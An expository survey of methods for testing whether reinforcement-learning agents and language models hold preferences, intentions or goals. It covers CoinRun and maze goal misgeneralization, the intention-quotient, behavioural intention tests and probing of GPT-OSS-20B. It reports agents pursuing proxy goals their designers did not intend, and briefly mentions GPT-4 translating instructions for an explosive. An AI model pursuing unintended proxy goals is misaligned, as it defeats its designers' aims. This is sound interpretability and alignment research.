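In a made-up task, an agent stands in front of two rooms and can enter only one. It has a 90 percent chance of getting 1 coin in room L and a 20 percent chance of getting 3 coins in room R. The episode then ends. Entering L is worth 0.9 coins on average and entering R is worth 0.6, so an agent that maximizes its expected number of coins enters L.

Now suppose the designer makes success certain in both rooms, and the agent learns about the change. L is now worth 1 and R is worth 3, so an agent that wants coins enters R. Its first choice showed a prospect preference for L, and its second shows an outcome preference for three coins over one. A value map from before the change would have ranked L above R, without showing that the agent prefers the contents of R.

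The second choice also distinguishes between agents that behaved identically in the first. An agent that liked L's blue walls would enter L both times. An agent that only wanted to avoid leaving empty-handed would enter L under the original odds but would have no reason to favor either room once success was certain.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

One way to start testing whether a bright spot on a value map reflects a preference is to redraw the map for a random policy. If the spot is still there, the rewards and dynamics are enough to explain it, as they were for cell A in the textbook grid. In the two-room task, an agent that pressed buttons at random might succeed 30 percent of the time in L and 2 percent in R. L would then score 0.3 and R 0.06, which is the same ranking without any preference. But a spot may disappear only because the random policy lacks the trained agent's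 skill there, and the trained agent may still want something at a spot that remains.

A controlled choice rules out more explanations. The experimenter offers two outcomes with equal distance, risk and difficulty, and swaps their positions between trials in case the agent tends to turn left. Langosco and colleagues came close to this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in random places. The agent went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it followed color rather than shape.

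Random placement favors neither object on average, but the distances can still differ in individual trials. The researchers left out trials in which the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem. They don't mention leaving out trials in which an agent heading for the line would have reached the gem first because it was on the way, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

Even a fair choice can mislead if the agent doesn't perceive the options as the experimenter does. The maze agent had never earned a reward from a gem. It may have been seeking anything yellow, mistaken the gem for a yellow line, or barely registered the red line. Putting the red line in a maze by itself would help check the last possibility.

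Moving the supposed goal shows whether the agent is after that goal or something that usually accompanies it. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

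An agent can reach a moved goal by accident. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a CoinRun agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline, which suggests it may not have been completely indifferent to coins. An agent may also want the goal but fail to recognize it or reach it in its new place, so it helps to check that the agent can still avoid obstacles and find its way around.

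A designer can measure how strong a preference is by charging more for an outcome until the agent stops choosing it. With success certain in both rooms, the designer could charge a toll to enter R. An agent that maximized coins would pay up to 2, because R holds two more coins than L. If the agent kept paying a toll of 5, it must be pursuing something else in R or not have learned what the toll was. An agent that entered R out of habit would pay any toll, so an agent that stops entering when the toll rises also gives evidence that its choice depends on what it gets.

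The closest example in Langosco and colleagues' experiments is a maze with keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

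The agent gave up some discounted reward for those keys, but not much. At its discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 5 percent. To find out how much the agent would give up for a key, the researchers would have had to lengthen the detours until it stopped making them.

### Agents that can't respond to new odds

Changing the odds or the toll is informative only if the agent can respond to the change. Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that an agent's policy becomes fixed when training ends. From then on, the agent looks up an action for its current state. If the designer makes the two rooms safe without changing how they look, such an agent will keep entering L because its input hasn't changed, so its choice wouldn't show that it likes L.

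Retraining is also a problem because rewarding coins would push almost any agent toward R, including one that used to like L's blue walls. The experimenter would learn what the new training produces rather than what the original agent wanted.

A better approach is to display the odds and the number of coins on each door from the start of training, and to vary both. The experimenter can then test the agent on combinations it has never seen, without further training. With a planning agent, the experimenter could instead change the odds in the agent's model of the environment.

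### Do model-free agents have desires at all?

A model-free agent learns by trial and error without building a model that predicts the results of its actions. DQN and the PPO agents in CoinRun and Crafter are model-free. Some people would deny that such an agent can want or intend anything, because they think intention requires planning and some grasp of cause and effect.

Ashton and Franklin disagree. They compare model-free agents to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, the fast, effortless thinking behind much of everyday behavior. Philosophers generally accept that people can do habitual things intentionally, without deliberating each time. Ashton and Franklin also cite a legal definition that doesn't mention planning, under which someone intends an outcome if they want it, believe that an action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

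Wanting is the hardest part of that definition to apply. Ashton and Franklin connect wanting to the agent's reward function, but the CoinRun agent received rewards only for coins and still ran past them. They also discuss a legal defense that could support the other side, in which courts have excused people for things they did in their sleep. Someone might argue that a model-free agent acts just as automatically.

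*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) examines how useful it is to describe a system in terms of goals. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that picks a move from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and explains its moves well.

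If a preference is a disposition that shows in choices, a model-free agent can have one. An agent that goes to the coin wherever the designer puts it has a disposition toward coins, even if it never plans. But the disposition may be narrow. A fixed policy that can follow a visible coin can't respond to a hidden change in the odds, so we should attribute the preference only in situations where the agent's choices follow the outcome.

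### Comparing a policy with the best and worst possible ones

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a measure for investigating accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. It is called the intention-quotient:

ρ(s) = [ P(s) − P_min(s) ] / [ P_max(s) − P_min(s) ]

P(s) is the probability that the event happens if the agent follows its policy from state s. P_max(s) and P_min(s) are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under consideration can produce. The quotient is 1 if the agent makes the event as likely as possible and 0 if it makes the event as unlikely as possible.

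P(s) is itself a state value, with a reward of 1 if the event happens and no discounting. The quotient corrects for favorable circumstances by measuring where the agent's policy falls between the worst and best policies.

The difference P_max(s) − P_min(s) is called the scope of agency, and the quotient means little when this difference is small. Suppose a car is sliding on ice toward a wall. It has a 92 percent chance of hitting the wall if its program never brakes and a 90 percent chance if the program brakes perfectly. A program that never brakes has a quotient of (0.92 − 0.90)/(0.92 − 0.90), or 1, which is the highest possible score, but the scope of agency is only 0.02. The program could hardly have prevented the crash, so its failure to brake is very weak evidence that it was trying to crash.

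In the researchers' simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road after a parked truck blocks the view. They required an average scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The original scene had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, so they reached no verdict. They then added similar scenes, varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. The table shows the results for three driving programs.

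| Driving program | Scenes needed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The measure also works as it should in the two-room task. Under the original odds, an agent that enters L has a quotient of 0 for getting three coins, but the scope is only 0.2, which is too low to conclude that the agent doesn't want them. Once success is certain, the scope is 1, and an agent that enters R has a quotient of 1.

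Calculating the quotient requires an accurate model of the environment and the agent's full policy. The quotient also doesn't account for what the agent believes, as Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. A car that rarely braked to save time could have a high quotient for hitting pedestrians, even if it gained nothing from hitting them.

### Would the agent still act if the outcome were guaranteed?

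In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that excludes side effects. Under their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. Similarly, even if a collision were certain, braking would still delay the hurried driving program, so it didn't intend the collision.

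In symbols, some alternative policy π̂ must satisfy

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π]

Here π is the agent's actual policy and U is its utility, or how good the result is for the agent. Y can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons for acting, none of them sufficient alone. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would do, because otherwise it could include side effects.

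Suppose the agent enters L under the original odds. If R were guaranteed to yield the same coins as L, R would be just as good, so the agent intends to get the coins. Painting R's walls blue would still leave R worth 0.6, compared with 0.9 for L, so the agent doesn't enter L for the walls.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing the agent's utility and beliefs. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioral version, in which an observer intervenes to guarantee the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would adopt the best policy after every such intervention and would switch policies only for a strict gain. A fixed policy that can't respond to the intervention doesn't meet this condition.

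Researchers applied the behavioral test to two CoinRun agents. One agent, which ran past coins, didn't change its behavior even when a coin was directly in front of it, so they concluded that it didn't intend to get the coin. The other, which was trained with coins in varied places, did change its behavior, so they concluded that it did intend to get the coin. Putting a coin nearby only approximates guaranteeing it, because the agent still has to collect it.

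The same test gives a sensible result in one conversation with the language model GPT-4 and a strange one in another. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. After the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioral test, this change in advice means that GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

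In the other conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. It is more likely that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about than that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, as a naive reading of the test implies. An experimenter who guarantees an outcome therefore has to avoid giving the agent other new information at the same time.

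### Agents and devices

Before asking what a system wants, an observer can ask whether its behavior calls for an explanation in terms of goals at all. Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations for a path through a small grid with four colored balloons. If the system is an agent, it is heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. If it is a device, it reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell in front of it. Starting with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

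P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [ P(path | agent) + P(path | device) ]

The table shows how well each explanation predicted six paths, measured by the negative logarithm of the path's probability. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
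| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92% probability) |

The direct route to a balloon favors the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. The slow route also favors it, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy path there was unlikely without a goal. The path that changed direction favors the agent explanation only because the researchers allowed for a change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent explanation's score was 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation's.

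These results depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. The only goals on the list were balloons, so the observer did not test whether the system that turns at walls wants to avoid walls. Adding "stay away from walls" might have changed the result.

Langosco and colleagues used the same method to distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal from agents that are lost. Instead of training agents, they used fixed rules to construct paths through a larger grid. Paths that led to the goal's old location after it had moved received a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths to the new location. Paths that were random until they met a memorized route received 0.07.

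### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that both could be measured in an AI system. Several groups have proposed measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system behaves as if it were pursuing something.

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues developed, which gives a random policy a score of zero, also depends on how hard the goal is. They tested it in a windy grid with a cliff, enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score fell as the goal got easier to reach. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. An easier environment can therefore raise a state's value while making success there weaker evidence of what the agent wants.

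The score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best explained the behavior. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent that wanted only those. The measure also gives the same score to the policy that best avoids a goal and the policy that best pursues it, so an observer has to check separately whether the agent is pursuing the goal or avoiding it.

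A low score can mean that the agent lacks the necessary skill. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this by testing an agent's capabilities and then calculating how well it could do if it used them fully. This lets them give a weak agent credit for doing its best.

*Intention-aware policy graphs*, by Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), describes a method for estimating an agent's intentions from its actions and surroundings, without access to its reward function or network. Observers summarize each situation in simple terms and propose a desire, such as delivering soup in a cooking game. The method then estimates how strongly the agent intends to fulfill that desire at each moment.

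Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, count a policy as goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for a sparse reward, one given in only a few situations. As a rough counterpart in language models, they trained versions of Llama 2 on either one random token or every token of each example. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training, even on a different set of math problems. This shows that training left a recognizable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further argument, since learning from fewer tokens isn't obviously the same as having a goal.

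Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. In a maze without cheese, no strategy for finding cheese is better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches earnestly. It is also unclear how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer could keep adding distinctions forever.

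Testing is still useful, although the second problem limits what a test can establish. An experimenter can swap one piece of cheese for another, or feed the mouse first, and see whether it still runs. The experimenter chooses which distinctions to test, but the result depends on what the mouse does. To check whether a peak on a value map reflects a preference for one thing over another, the experimenter only needs to test that distinction.

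### Comparing internal activity with behavior

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioral tests of the language model GPT-OSS-20B with measurements of its internal activity. The model moved through text-based grids toward a marked goal, one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, so the results probably did not come from a habit of moving in one direction.

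They also gave the model two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3 percent of the time. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often the model would take the same route without the key, which may not be 50 percent. In another grid with a useless key, the model picked it up only 17 percent of the time, but 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

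To examine what the model represented about each grid, the researchers used probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 to 75 percent of the cells correctly. Its estimates of where the model and the goal were tended to be less than two steps off, but it often missed walls.

Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on these reconstructed grids. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. (A belief map can serve a similar purpose for a Q-learning agent.)

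Some of those matches would happen by chance, since one or two of the four directions are usually optimal on any grid. The model's moves also generally fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers think this is because they reduced the probe's imprecise estimate of the goal's position to a single square. When they allowed for several likely positions, the reconstructed grids accounted for more of the moves.

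The probes mainly detected information the model had encoded about its surroundings. They could locate the goal because the prompt had marked it and the researchers had trained the probes to find it. They would not have detected an unexpected goal, such as collecting keys, which showed up only in the model's behavior.

Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on what the model does. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The evidence would be stronger if researchers changed only the goal's location in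 the model's internal map and the model then walked to the new location. Such an edit would be an internal version of moving the coin in CoinRun.
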